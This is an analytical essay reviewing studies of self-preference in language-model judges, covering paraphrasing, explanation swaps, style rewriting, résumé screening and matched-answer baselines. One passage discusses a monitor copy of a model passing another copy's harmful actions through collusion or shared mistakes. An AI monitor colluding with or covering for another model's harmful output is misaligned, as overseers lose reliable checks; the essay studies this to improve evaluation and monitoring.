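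The paraphrase may have removed noise. Differences in wording vary from pair to pair and sometimes favor the rival's answer. When all the answers are written in the same style, the rival loses this occasional advantage, and the judge's choices match its belief more consistently.

Rewriting the rival answer in the judge's style can increase harmful self-preference, even when the judge favours its own style and its belief in its conclusion is no stronger than before. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the conclusion always gives the judge's answer an advantage of 1. The wording adds an advantage that averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1, and other influences average zero, also with a standard deviation of 1. If the wording and other influences vary independently and follow normal distributions, and the judge picks its own answer whenever the total is above zero, it will do so in 82%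 of pairs. Making the wording equal removes both the 0.3 and its variation, which raises the figure to 84%.

Dropping the verdicts that change with the order of the answers could have a similar effect. Suppose that, in 100 harmful pairs, the judge consistently picks its own answer in 50, consistently picks the rival's in 30, and changes its verdict with the order in the other 20. Its harmful self-preference is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If the paraphrase makes it consistently pick its own answer in 15 of those 20 pairs, the rate becomes 65 out of 95, or 68.4%, even though no verdict has moved from the rival's answer to its own. The number of discarded verdicts before and after the paraphrase would show how much this contributed.

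### Swapping the reasons

Judge paraphrasing makes the wording equal, so it cannot show how a judge behaves when wording and belief pull in opposite directions. Mahbub and Feng tested this by exchanging the explanations. The judge wrote a reason for the rival's option, and the rival wrote a reason for the judge's option. In terms of the leap-year question, there are four possible answers:

| | In the judge's wording | In the rival's wording |
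|---|---|---|
| **The judge's conclusion (wrong)** | "To find the day number, let us add up the months. January has 31 days and February has 28, so 1 March is day 60." | "Day 60. That's 31 + 28, plus one." |
| **The rival's conclusion (correct)** | "To find the day number, let us add up the months. January has 31 days and February has 29, so 1 March is day 61." | "Day 61. That's 31 + 29, plus one." |

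An ordinary comparison is between the judge's "day 60" and the rival's "Day 61". Judge paraphrasing compares the two answers in the left-hand column. The swap compares the rival's terse "Day 60" with the long "day 61" in the judge's wording, so the judge has to choose between an answer with its own conclusion and one in its own style. Its preference for the answer with its own conclusion is c − w.

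The three stronger judges (Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the explanation for it. The two weaker judges became less accurate, because they kept their wrong option more often when the rival had explained it. Mahbub and Feng take the stronger judges' result as further evidence that stronger models recognise their own writing and prefer it, even when it contradicts their original choice.

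One version of *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* reports that the stronger judges kept their original selection in most examples after the swap. An explanation's authorship can therefore change some verdicts, but most follow the conclusion the judge believes.

Better reasoning would explain the results for both groups of judges, even if no judge recognised its own writing. When a strong judge explains the correct option, it probably gives a better argument than the weaker rival did. When a strong rival explains a weak judge's wrong option, that option gets a better argument too. In both cases the judge moves towards the conclusion that the stronger model now supports.

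The post says that quality could explain these choices and describes an attempt to control for it. When the rivals were also limited to the three stronger models, whose reasons should be of similar quality, the judges still moved towards the option they had explained themselves, but by less. Quality therefore probably accounts for part of the original effect. The rest is better evidence that judges prefer their own explanations, because if the quality of a reason depended only on who wrote it, three models that judge only each other could not all have better reasons than their rivals.

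But quality may also depend on which option a model has to defend. In the swap, both models argue for an option they had rejected. A strong rival that can identify the right answer may argue weakly for the wrong one, which the judge had originally defended as correct. The judge now has to argue for the correct option and may find good evidence for it in the passage. For this reason, even the strongest models might choose the wrong option less often after the swap. Verdicts from judges that had written neither explanation could show whether the new arguments for the correct option were more convincing in general, but Mahbub and Feng do not report such verdicts for the swapped pairs.

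The post also covers pairs in which the judge's original answer was correct but a weaker model wrote the explanation for it. Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 kept their original answer in more than half of these samples. This suggests that a judge's belief in an answer often outweighs poor reasoning for it, although the judges could also just have known the correct answer.

Even if the remaining effect comes from the judges' preference for their own explanations, it need not involve self-recognition. The task did not require the judges to identify who had written each explanation. They may have favored their own because the phrasing was familiar, or because the argument rested on the kind of evidence they usually look for.

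The paraphrase and swap results are easy to reconcile for the weaker judges. If these judges prefer the rival's explanations to their own, w is negative. Rewriting the rival answer in their own style then removes its advantage, and swapping the explanations gives that advantage to their wrong option. Both changes should increase harmful self-preference, as Mahbub and Feng report.

The stronger judges' results are harder to explain. The swap suggests that these judges prefer their own explanations (w is positive). If so, the paraphrase should have made the correct answer more attractive to them. Mahbub and Feng use DeepSeek-V3 as their leading example of the bias coming back after the paraphrase. No fixed values of c and w can produce both an increase after the paraphrase and a decrease after the swap.

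Adding noise resolves the conflict. With the invented numbers above, reversing the effect of the wording lowers the judge's preference for its own conclusion from 82% to 69%, while making the wording equal raises it to 84%. A damaged paraphrase could also explain the conflict, provided that the correct answer lost more from the rewriting than it gained from the judge's style. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

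### What the paraphrase means for perplexity

Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, so the increase does not settle whether judges favour text with low perplexity, as Wataoka and colleagues propose. If they do, rewriting a rival answer in the judge's own style should make it more predictable to the judge, and so more attractive. The increase would be strong evidence against the proposal if the paraphrase made the answers equally familiar to the judge, but we can't assume that it did.

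A rival's answer rewritten in the judge's style still states a conclusion to which the judge assigns a low probability. Suppose an answer has 25 tokens, of which three carry its conclusion. When the answer is in the rival's own words, the judge gives each of those three a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 22 a probability of 0.4, so the perplexity is about 3.2. A perfect imitation of the judge's style might raise the 22 to 0.8 and leave the other three unchanged, which would lower the perplexity to about 1.7. The judge's own answer, with all 25 tokens at 0.8, would have a perplexity of 1.25, so a preference for predictable text would still favour it.

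This explains why some self-preference could remain, but not why it should increase, since the gap has become much smaller. For it to increase, the paraphrase would have to raise the perplexity of the rival answer. That might happen because a model told to reword an answer may write differently than it would if simply asked the question. Also, when a reason borrows phrases from the passage, a judge that has just read the passage can easily predict them, and rewording could replace them with less expected ones.

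Anyone with the texts could check this, since all five judges have public weights and Mahbub and Feng state that their online repository contains all the models' answers and verdicts. A useful measurement would separate the tokens that state the conclusion from the rest. If the paraphrase lowered perplexity on the remaining tokens and judges still favoured their own answers more, familiar phrasing could hardly be the main cause. Wataoka and colleagues' proposal would then hold only if the probability of the claim matters more than the probability of the phrasing, which would make it very close to the shared-belief explanation.

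### Whether anyone can eliminate self-preference

Mahbub and Feng write that the paraphrase reveals "the impossibility of a complete elimination of self-preference", since eliminating it would require the judge's decisions to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. An experiment with five judges on one dataset cannot show that complete elimination is impossible. The claim depends on an argument about what judging involves, and that argument holds whether or not the paraphrase kept the rival answers intact.

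A reader made much the same argument in a comment on a forum post about the study by Panickssery and colleagues. Two copies of one model give more similar answers than two different models do, so each copy is more likely to mark the other's answer as correct. The reader added that the same would happen if one person answered in one sitting and graded in another. Rewording the answers would not stop this, because the grader would still tend to give the same answer as the writer.

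The argument is convincing for self-preference in the broad sense, but it would be a mistake to eliminate all of that preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were objectively better, so a judge that never favoured its own answers would have to reject many correct ones.

Harmful self-preference could disappear even if a judge's decisions still depended on its beliefs, because a judge whose beliefs were always right would show none. Judges can also correct themselves to some extent, since the passage is in the prompt. GLM-4.5-Air usually chose the rival's correct answer in the harmful cases even before any editing, so a judge's first answer to a question evidently does not determine its later verdict.

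Outside information can also help, but it doesn't remove the influence of belief. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that were given a reference answer to grade against. The judges' scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training, which supports Mahbub and Feng's view that belief is a strong influence. Mahbub and Feng recommend that developers do not let a model judge comparisons that include its own answers, and that they use a majority vote of several judges. Both measures reduce the chance that the grader shares the writer's mistake, though models that make the same mistake will still outvote one that does not.

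Mahbub and Feng suggest the more modest aim of stopping judges from relying too much on their prior beliefs. How much a judge should rely on those beliefs depends on how often they are right. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was correct in 66% of its pairs. With no other information, it would do best to choose its own answer every time, which would make it right in 66% of pairs but give it a harmful self-preference rate of 100%. The prior odds in favour of its own answer are 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.9 to 1, so it should switch only when the rival's explanation provides stronger evidence than that for the rival's answer.

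DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of pairs, but by this standard that does not prove it relied too heavily on its beliefs. When the evidence is weak, a judge should choose the more likely answer more often than that answer is correct. A judge relies too heavily on its beliefs when it ignores evidence that should change its verdict. To measure this, researchers would need to know how strongly the passage and the rival's explanation support the correct option, which the answer key doesn't show.

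The result also affects plans to have one copy of a model check another copy's work for harmful actions. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* treats harmful self-preference as a form of collusion, in which a monitor lets a copy's output pass because of cues in the text. Paraphrasing the output before the monitor reads it might remove those cues. Paraphrasing would not help if the monitor approves a bad action because it makes the same mistake as the copy that took it, which can happen without either copy recognising the other or signalling to it.

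## Rewriting both answers into a common style

Judge paraphrasing changes only the rival answer, so traces of the rewriting, as well as the new style, may affect the judge's choice. Chen, Wang and colleagues avoided this imbalance by having a third model rewrite both answers. Self-preference usually fell, whereas Mahbub and Feng found that it rose when the judge rewrote only the rival answer. The two results may be compatible, because Chen, Wang and colleagues used open-ended instructions, which have no single correct answer for a judge to agree with. Much of the fall in self-preference may also be due to a change in answer quality.

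### The style experiment

Each pair consisted of a large and a small model from the same family, both answering AlpacaEval instructions. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an "attractive" style and, separately, in a "humorous" one. Chen, Wang and colleagues dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel because it had helped to write the answers, which left GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash. The two models in each pair then judged the originals and both rewritten versions.

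The strength of this design is that DeepSeek-V3's tendencies appear in both answers. If it corrects typos or overuses a phrase, neither answer gains an advantage, and a judge that penalizes its style will do so in both answers.

The following DBG scores, in percentage points, are calculated from the published win rates. Each score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold panel gives those answers. "Instruct" marks models trained further to follow instructions, and the others are base models.

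| Judge | Original answers | Attractive | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.3 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | −3.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The average falls from 6.5 points to 3.7 in the attractive style and 3.0 in the humorous one. The paper's text illustrates this drop with the Llama base models in the attractive style and the Qwen Instruct models in the humorous style. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score nearly tripled in the attractive style.

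The small scores depend heavily on which models are on the panel. Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.3 on the original answers, but only 0.4 on the same answers when the panel still included DeepSeek-V3. Removing that one model changed the score by more than the attractive style did. A panel of two also has no majority when its members disagree.

Comparing the two judges in each pair avoids the need for the panel. Llama-3.1-70B chose its own original answers 72.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B chose those same answers 50.5% of the time, a difference of 22 points. Averaged over the four pairs, this difference was 13 points for the originals, about 7 for the attractive style and 6 for the humorous one. The difference was therefore smaller after the rewrite, but it could have shrunk even if the judges' preference for their own answers had not changed.

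### A narrower gap in quality

Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by far the most, although its choices hardly changed. It picked its own answer 49.5% of the time before the attractive rewrite and 49.8% afterwards. The score fell because the gold panel preferred those answers more often after the rewrite, with its rate rising from 30.8% to 42.6%.

A judge that chose at random would have scored 19.2 points on the originals (50 − 30.8) and 7.4 on the attractive versions (50 − 42.6), very close to the actual scores of 18.7 and 7.2. A judge with no self-preference and no ability to tell the answers apart would therefore be expected to produce the paper's clearest example of style reducing self-preference.

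The quality gap narrowed in three of the four pairs, where the panel's win rate for the larger model fell by 8 to 14 points. DeepSeek-V3 writes better than the small models, and it probably improved some of their weaker answers as it rewrote them. The gap did not narrow for the base Qwen models, but the panel had rated them almost equal before the rewriting.

In the formula with δ and b, a narrower gap should raise a biased judge's score, but it lowers the score of a judge that often guesses. The second effect probably matters more here, because the small judges showed most of the self-preference before the rewrite. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose its own answers 49.5% of the time after the humorous rewrite, up from 40.7%. Its score still fell, because the panel's rate for those answers rose by more, from 32.3% to 43.6%.

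Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fits this account less easily. The gap in quality narrowed by more than half, but its self-preference score stayed near 8 points. After the humorous rewrite, it chose its own answers 52.7% of the time, while the panel chose them 45.1% of the time. Perhaps its self-preference survived the change of style. It may also have been less able to tell the rewritten answers apart, since 52.7% is close to the 50% expected from random choice.

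A fairer comparison would keep only the instructions on which the panel gave the same verdict before and after the rewrite. If judges chose their own answers less often after the rewrite in cases where the panel preferred the rival's answer both times, a general narrowing of the gap between the answers would be a much less likely explanation.

### Whether the meaning survived

Chen, Wang and colleagues used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, to check whether rewriting changed the answers' meaning. They plotted the embeddings of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers before and after the rewrite with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a flat map. The original and rewritten answers overlapped heavily, and they concluded that the rewrite had little effect on meaning.

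The overlap shows that the two sets of answers cover much the same topics, but not that each rewritten answer lies close to its own original or that correct statements stayed correct. "1 March is day 60" and "1 March is day 61" would probably have nearly the same embedding, although only the second is right in a leap year. The plot would also be unlikely to reveal a clearer explanation, a missing caveat or a joke that makes instructions harder to follow.

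The check covered only the large Llama Instruct model, but the small models' answers had more room for improvement. The panel's verdicts are more informative about quality than this check, and they changed by 10 points or more in several comparisons. Either the rewrite changed the relative quality of the answers, or the panel had been rewarding style in the originals. If the panel had been rewarding style, the gold judgment does not meet the DBG score's requirement that it measure quality separately from style.

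### Fingerprints that survive rewriting

Some self-preference remained after the rewrite, and Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may be responsible. The judges might also still have recognized their own answers. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that rewriting leaves traces of the author. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time on answers it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing.

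GPT-4o mini then rewrote all the answers, and Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the results. The classifiers were still 91.4% accurate on paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. The researchers infer that models also differ in what they include. A paraphrase may also preserve the order of points and the layout, and a classifier given only formatting marks, such as headings and bullet points, was 73.1% accurate.

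These classifiers learned from thousands of rewritten examples, which a judge does not have. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tested a classifier that had no such examples. It used word frequencies and was trained only on original reports on financial risk by seven models. It identified which model wrote the original reports 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the reports and to 29.0% after they were rewritten in the style of company filings. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

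The restyled texts still carried traces of their authors. A second classifier, based on character sequences, correctly classified 49.0% of them when trained only on originals and 99.3% when its training included restyled examples. Its accuracy was 83.4% when its training included other kinds of rewriting but not restyling.

A judge is probably more like the classifier trained only on the original style. It may be familiar with its own usual phrasing, but it has not been trained to recognize its answers after DeepSeek-V3 has made them humorous. If so, a common style would hide authorship from the judge fairly well, even though a classifier trained on the rewritten answers could recover it. But a judge sees only two candidates and can compare both with the answer it would have given. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not report whether the judges could still identify their own answers, so it is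 unclear how well the common style hid authorship from them.

The choice of pairs also limits what the experiment can show about style. Every pair came from one family, so there was probably less difference in style to remove. Sun and colleagues could tell the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models apart 83.4% of the time, compared with 96% or more when they paired the smaller Qwen model with similar-sized models from other companies.

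### Training two models on the same answers

Instead of rewriting finished answers, researchers can train two models to write alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat-200k, a collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. They compared this pair with the untouched base models and with the Instruct versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained in their own ways. The figures below are percentages, with DBG scores in points:

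| Versions compared | Gold win rate for Llama | Llama's win rate for itself | Llama's DBG score | Qwen's DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.9 | 44.4 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned on UltraChat | 43.7 | 45.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Instruct | 47.9 | 54.0 | 6.1 | 7.6 |

The published paper's text attributes the scores of 10.5 and 2.1 to the Instruct models, but its chart shows they belong to the base models. The correction matters because the fall from 10.5 to 2.1 has the same weakness as the Llama-3.1-8B result in the style experiment. The win rate Llama gave itself barely changed, and its score fell because the panel rated its answers more highly.

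The comparison with the Instruct models is more persuasive. The panel rated the Instruct models' answers as even closer in quality than the UltraChat pair's, but the Instruct models' scores were several times higher, so a narrow gap in quality is not enough to produce low scores. Shared training data may explain the UltraChat pair's lower scores, although the Instruct models also had longer and more varied training, which could have affected their judging in other ways.

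Fine-tuning on the same data makes models write more alike. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on UltraChat, their classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. But this training also gives both models similar standards for what a good answer contains. Lower self-preference could therefore come from familiar wording, from the judge's greater difficulty recognizing its own answers, or from agreement about content, and the test cannot separate these causes.

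Varying style while keeping knowledge mostly the same might better separate the effects of style and beliefs. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma, and could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. The copies write differently but share most of their underlying knowledge. If each preferred its own answers to the other's, different beliefs would be a less likely explanation than for two unrelated models.

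### Product descriptions from people and models

*AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito and colleagues, left style alone and held the facts fixed, so that the two texts described the same thing and differed mainly in who wrote them. Żatuchin's reanalysis of its data found that models generally preferred model-written text but showed little sign of self-preference. The five models favoured GPT-3.5's product descriptions as well as GPT-4's, choosing GPT-3.5's over human ones 55% to 76% of the time. People chose GPT-3.5's descriptions only 29% of the time and GPT-4's 36%.

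People sometimes share the judges' preference for model text. In a preliminary comparison in *AI-AI Bias*, people chose GPT-4's paper abstracts over human-written ones in 167 of 255 cases. The paper describes this human baseline as a small, best-effort sample.

The order of the texts can also create a false appearance of self-preference or hide a real one. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than it chose other models'. But its verdict depended on which text came first in 72% of cases involving its own descriptions, compared with 26% for the others. Where it gave the same verdict in both orders, it chose its own descriptions 2 points more often.

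The result also depends on the statistical method. The data contain 21,828 valid choices but only 75 combinations of judge, writer and type of text. Żatuchin shows that analysing the individual choices, even with an allowance for repeated items, would have found a highly significant preference for the judges' own text. The shares varied between combinations about four times more than chance in the individual choices would explain, so he tested the combinations instead and found no reliable effect. He declares a business interest, since he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but his figures come from public data that others can check.

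### Résumés with the same career behind them

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang removed the opening summary from 2,245 résumés written before language models were in wide use, then had several models write a new one from the rest of each résumé. A judge model saw only two summaries for the same résumé, its own and one by the applicant or another model, and picked the stronger.

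They measured bias as the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own summary minus the share in which it picked the other. A bias of 82% therefore means the judge chose its own 91% of the time. Against human summaries, the larger models had biases of 67% to 82% after a regression that adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, had a bias of 11.6%.

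These adjustments are unlikely to remove all differences in quality. The models had to write between 32 and 84 words, the middle range of the human summaries, but the human summaries ran from 3 words to 1,216. A regression can control for length, but not easily for how convincing or well chosen the details are. The judge also didn't have the rest of the résumé, so it could not detect exaggerated claims.

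Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting, with five human-written résumés and five versions with summaries written by the judge competing for four interviews. Across 24 occupations, the versions with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. This result is a practical concern for applicants who write their own résumés, but it does not show that applicants do better by using the employer's model than by using a different one.

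The comparisons between models are more relevant to that question. The unadjusted biases can be converted into the share of pairs in which each judge chose the first model's summary:

| Summaries compared | First model as judge | Second model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 64% | about 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B | about 85% | 53% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | about 73% | 49% |

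GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and chose them slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 did. The choices in that pair are easier to explain if both models judged DeepSeek-V3's summaries to be better than if each favoured its own. In the other two pairs, each judge chose its own summaries more often than the other judge chose them, but Llama split its choices almost evenly. Xu and colleagues randomised the order of the summaries, so a judge that usually picked the first one would also end up near 50%. They did not ask for a second verdict with the order reversed, which could have revealed such a bias.

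After the regression adjustments, only DeepSeek-V3 still showed clear self-preference, with biases of 15.5% against Llama and 12% against GPT-4o. In a second check that used human annotators' verdicts as the gold judgment, none of the three models showed a significant bias against another model. But each comparison had only three annotators with 30 pairs each. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 12.9%, with a 95% interval from −21.9% to 47.3%, so a substantial bias in either direction remains possible. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that models consistently prefer their own résumés to those of other models.

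Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to self-recognition and tried to reduce it by telling judges not to consider whether a human or an AI had written a résumé. Llama's bias against human summaries fell from 79% to 30%, but DeepSeek-V3's fell only from 72% to 60%. Because the instruction mentions AI in general, its effect may show that judges favoured model-written text, but not that they recognised their own. A vote with two small models reduced the bias further, to between 23% and 30%. Even two voters choosing at random would halve the bias, and they would weaken a justified preference just as much.

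The design can't separate a judge's preference for its own summaries from a preference for model-written summaries in general, because each judge compared its own summaries with human ones but didn't compare another model's summaries with human ones. With verdicts on that second comparison, one could use Żatuchin's calculation to find how much of the 67% to 82% comes from the general preference.

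In a further check, the models edited the applicant's existing summary instead of writing a new one. This is the closest counterpart to the style experiment, because the edited versions start from the same text and describe the same career. DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own edits after the regression adjustments, with a bias of 23.2% against GPT-4o and 8.5% against Llama. Its own style may be the reason, but better editing could also explain part of the preference, since GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own in the main experiment.

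## Comparing the judge's answers with equally good or bad answers by others

Rewriting an answer can change its quality, which makes any change in the judge's preference hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the answers unchanged and comparing answers whose quality they know or have matched. Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, so they knew when a judge was right to prefer its own answer.

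They had eleven open models judge their own answers against those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH-500, the Python problems in MBPP+, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They chose their own answers more often too, and much of that preference was deserved. But the stronger models were also more likely to choose their own answer when only the rival was right. These are some of the results for MMLU, in per cent:

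| Judge | Chose its own answer, all questions | Chose its own answer when only the rival was right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.5 | 73.5 |

Chen, Wei and colleagues compare the two columns and conclude that strong models are overconfident when they are wrong. However, the columns seem to come from different sets of verdicts. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer over Llama-3.2-1B's on 6 of the 500 problems (1.2%). Its reported harmful self-preference in the same pairing is 72.7%, which requires at least 8 such choices (8 out of 11). Judges could declare a tie, but the harmful rates probably come from verdicts without that option. If so, the small models' low rates in the first column may mostly reflect ties.

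The harmful rates are also unweighted averages across rivals. Qwen2.5-72B's 86% rate on MATH-500 is the average of 100% against each of five rivals, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. The five include very weak models, which were probably rarely right when Qwen was wrong, so some of the 100% figures may be based on only a few problems.

Even an exact harmful rate would not by itself show that a judge favours its wrong answers because they are its own. A judge that got a question wrong may be bad at judging anyone's answers to it. It may guess, or it may prefer "day 60" whoever wrote it, and so often choose its own wrong answers.

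### Substituting another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues address this problem with a matched-answer baseline. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than the rival's and look for other models whose answers were also worse than that rival answer. They then repeat the comparison with one of these substitutes in place of the judge's own answer. Self-preference is what remains after subtraction:

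excess = average of [ p(judge picks its own answer over the rival's) − p(judge picks the substitute over the rival's) ]

When a question has several substitutes, they average the judge's probabilities for them. A t-test then checks whether the average excess is above zero.

Suppose that a judge gives its own wrong answer, "day 60", a probability of 0.70 against the correct "Day 61", and gives the substitute, another model's "It is the 60th day", 0.65. On a second question, it gives its own wrong answer 0.40 and the substitute 0.45. Both averages are 0.55, so the excess is zero, although the judge's average for its own wrong answers would look like strong harmful self-preference without the comparison.

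Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 evaluation pairs, using the designs of four earlier papers. They included the reading-comprehension test of Mahbub and Feng, with three of its five main judges:

| Judge | Average probability for its own wrong answer | Excess over substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |

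Llama-4-Scout slightly favoured its own wrong answers, while the other two judges were more likely to favour a wrong answer if another model had written it. Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answer a probability of about 26% against the two strong rivals and 51% against the two weak ones, so the raw rate depended mainly on how convincing the rival was. The subtraction removed most of that difference, leaving an excess of between 5.8 and 8.0 points against all four. Roytburg and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3, Mahbub and Feng's leading example of harmful self-preference, as a judge, and they did not report the comparison for answers that the judge had paraphrased.

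The excess was strongly negative for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. For GPT-4 it was −17.8 points on CNN/DailyMail and −22.8 on XSUM, and for GPT-3.5 it was −22.2 and −19.8. This probably doesn't show a bias against the judges' own summaries, because the substitutes came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 for GPT-4. GPT-5, which supplied the gold judgment, had rated both the judge's summary and the substitute below the rival's, but summaries aren't simply right or wrong, so the substitute could still be much better than the judge's.

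The evidence of self-preference was clearest on MMLU. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the excess rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess, at 23.3 points. The excess was significantly above zero for seven of the eleven judges.

### How much self-preference the baseline removes

Roytburg and colleagues summarise their findings inconsistently. They write in the abstract that 51% of earlier results remain statistically significant, but in the introduction that 50% lose significance and 44% show no bias or a negative one. In their detailed results, the excess is significantly above zero in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset (52%) and zero or negative in 21 (39%). The abstract's figure is therefore about right, and the 44% is too high.

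Even the 28 may include some false positives. With 54 tests and no correction for their number, two or three could pass by chance if no judge had any self-preference. Each test also treats its comparisons as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because some comparisons share a question. For Llama-4-Scout, for example, the reading test supplied 2,146 comparisons from a set of only 2,086 questions.

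Their best-known claim is that the judge's poor judgment explains 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure matches the average percentage drop across the 50 combinations that do not involve news summaries. Including the summaries would raise the average to 93.5%.

The excess in percentage points is more informative than the percentage drop, which makes the remaining bias look too small. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answers 60% of the time and equally wrong substitutes from other models 40% of the time. Its excess is 20 points, a serious bias, but the drop from 60 to 20 implies that the baseline explains two-thirds of its self-preference. A negative excess counts as a drop of more than 100%, so judges that favour other models' answers offset the bias of those that favour their own.

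The baseline also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges that reasoned this way chose their own wrong answers less often. On MATH-500, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. Roytburg and colleagues found that the same judge's probability for its own wrong answers fell only slightly, from 49.7% to 46.6%, while its excess over the baseline rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points.

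They describe the effect of reasoning as inconsistent and write that self-preference rose on MMLU. The raw rate did rise there for four of the five judges they tested, but the excess fell for all five. Across the three datasets, the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and dataset. This comparison is rough because the numbers of cases with and without reasoning differ greatly, but it is more favourable to reasoning as a remedy than their summary is.

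### The same wrong answer in different words

A substitute may be wrong in a different way from the judge's own answer. If the judge's answer puts 1 March at day 60 and the substitute puts it at day 62, the judge may prefer its own answer only because it agrees with the conclusion. In an appendix, Roytburg and colleagues therefore keep only substitutes that reach the same wrong answer as the judge. This is the reverse of judge paraphrasing, because the conclusion stays fixed while the wording and reasoning vary. If agreement with the conclusion caused the excess, the excess should disappear.

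These are the results in percentage points, averaged over MATH-500, MBPP+ and MMLU. The standard errors are for the third column:

| Judge | Excess, all substitutes | Excess, same wrong answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.6 | −1.9 | 2.1 |
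| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 | −3.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.7 | −3.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 | −4.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | −5.4 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −9.6 | −9.1 | 2.4 |

Three large judges still clearly favoured their own version of the same wrong answer. Agreement with the conclusion cannot explain this, so the cause must be something else in their text, perhaps familiar wording, recognised authorship or a better argument for the wrong answer. For the other eight judges, the test gave no evidence that any of these added to harmful self-preference. These judges may still often choose their own wrong answers, but they choose the same answer from another model at least as often.

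The appendix's figures disagree with the main results, which weakens it as evidence. Gemma-2-27B has a positive excess on all three datasets in the main results, so the appendix's figure of −6.8 cannot be an average of them. The appendix must use different data or a different calculation. It is also unclear what counts as the same wrong answer for MBPP+, since faulty programs have no final answer to compare. Questions on which two models make the same mistake may also be unusual, because they may contain a common trap.

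### Where matching can fail

A substitute that resembles the judge's own writing can hide self-preference. If the judge favours its own style, both answers gain the same advantage and the excess is zero. Models from the judge's own family are the most likely to write such substitutes. Roytburg and colleagues removed these models and report only marginal differences, but models from different companies can also write alike.

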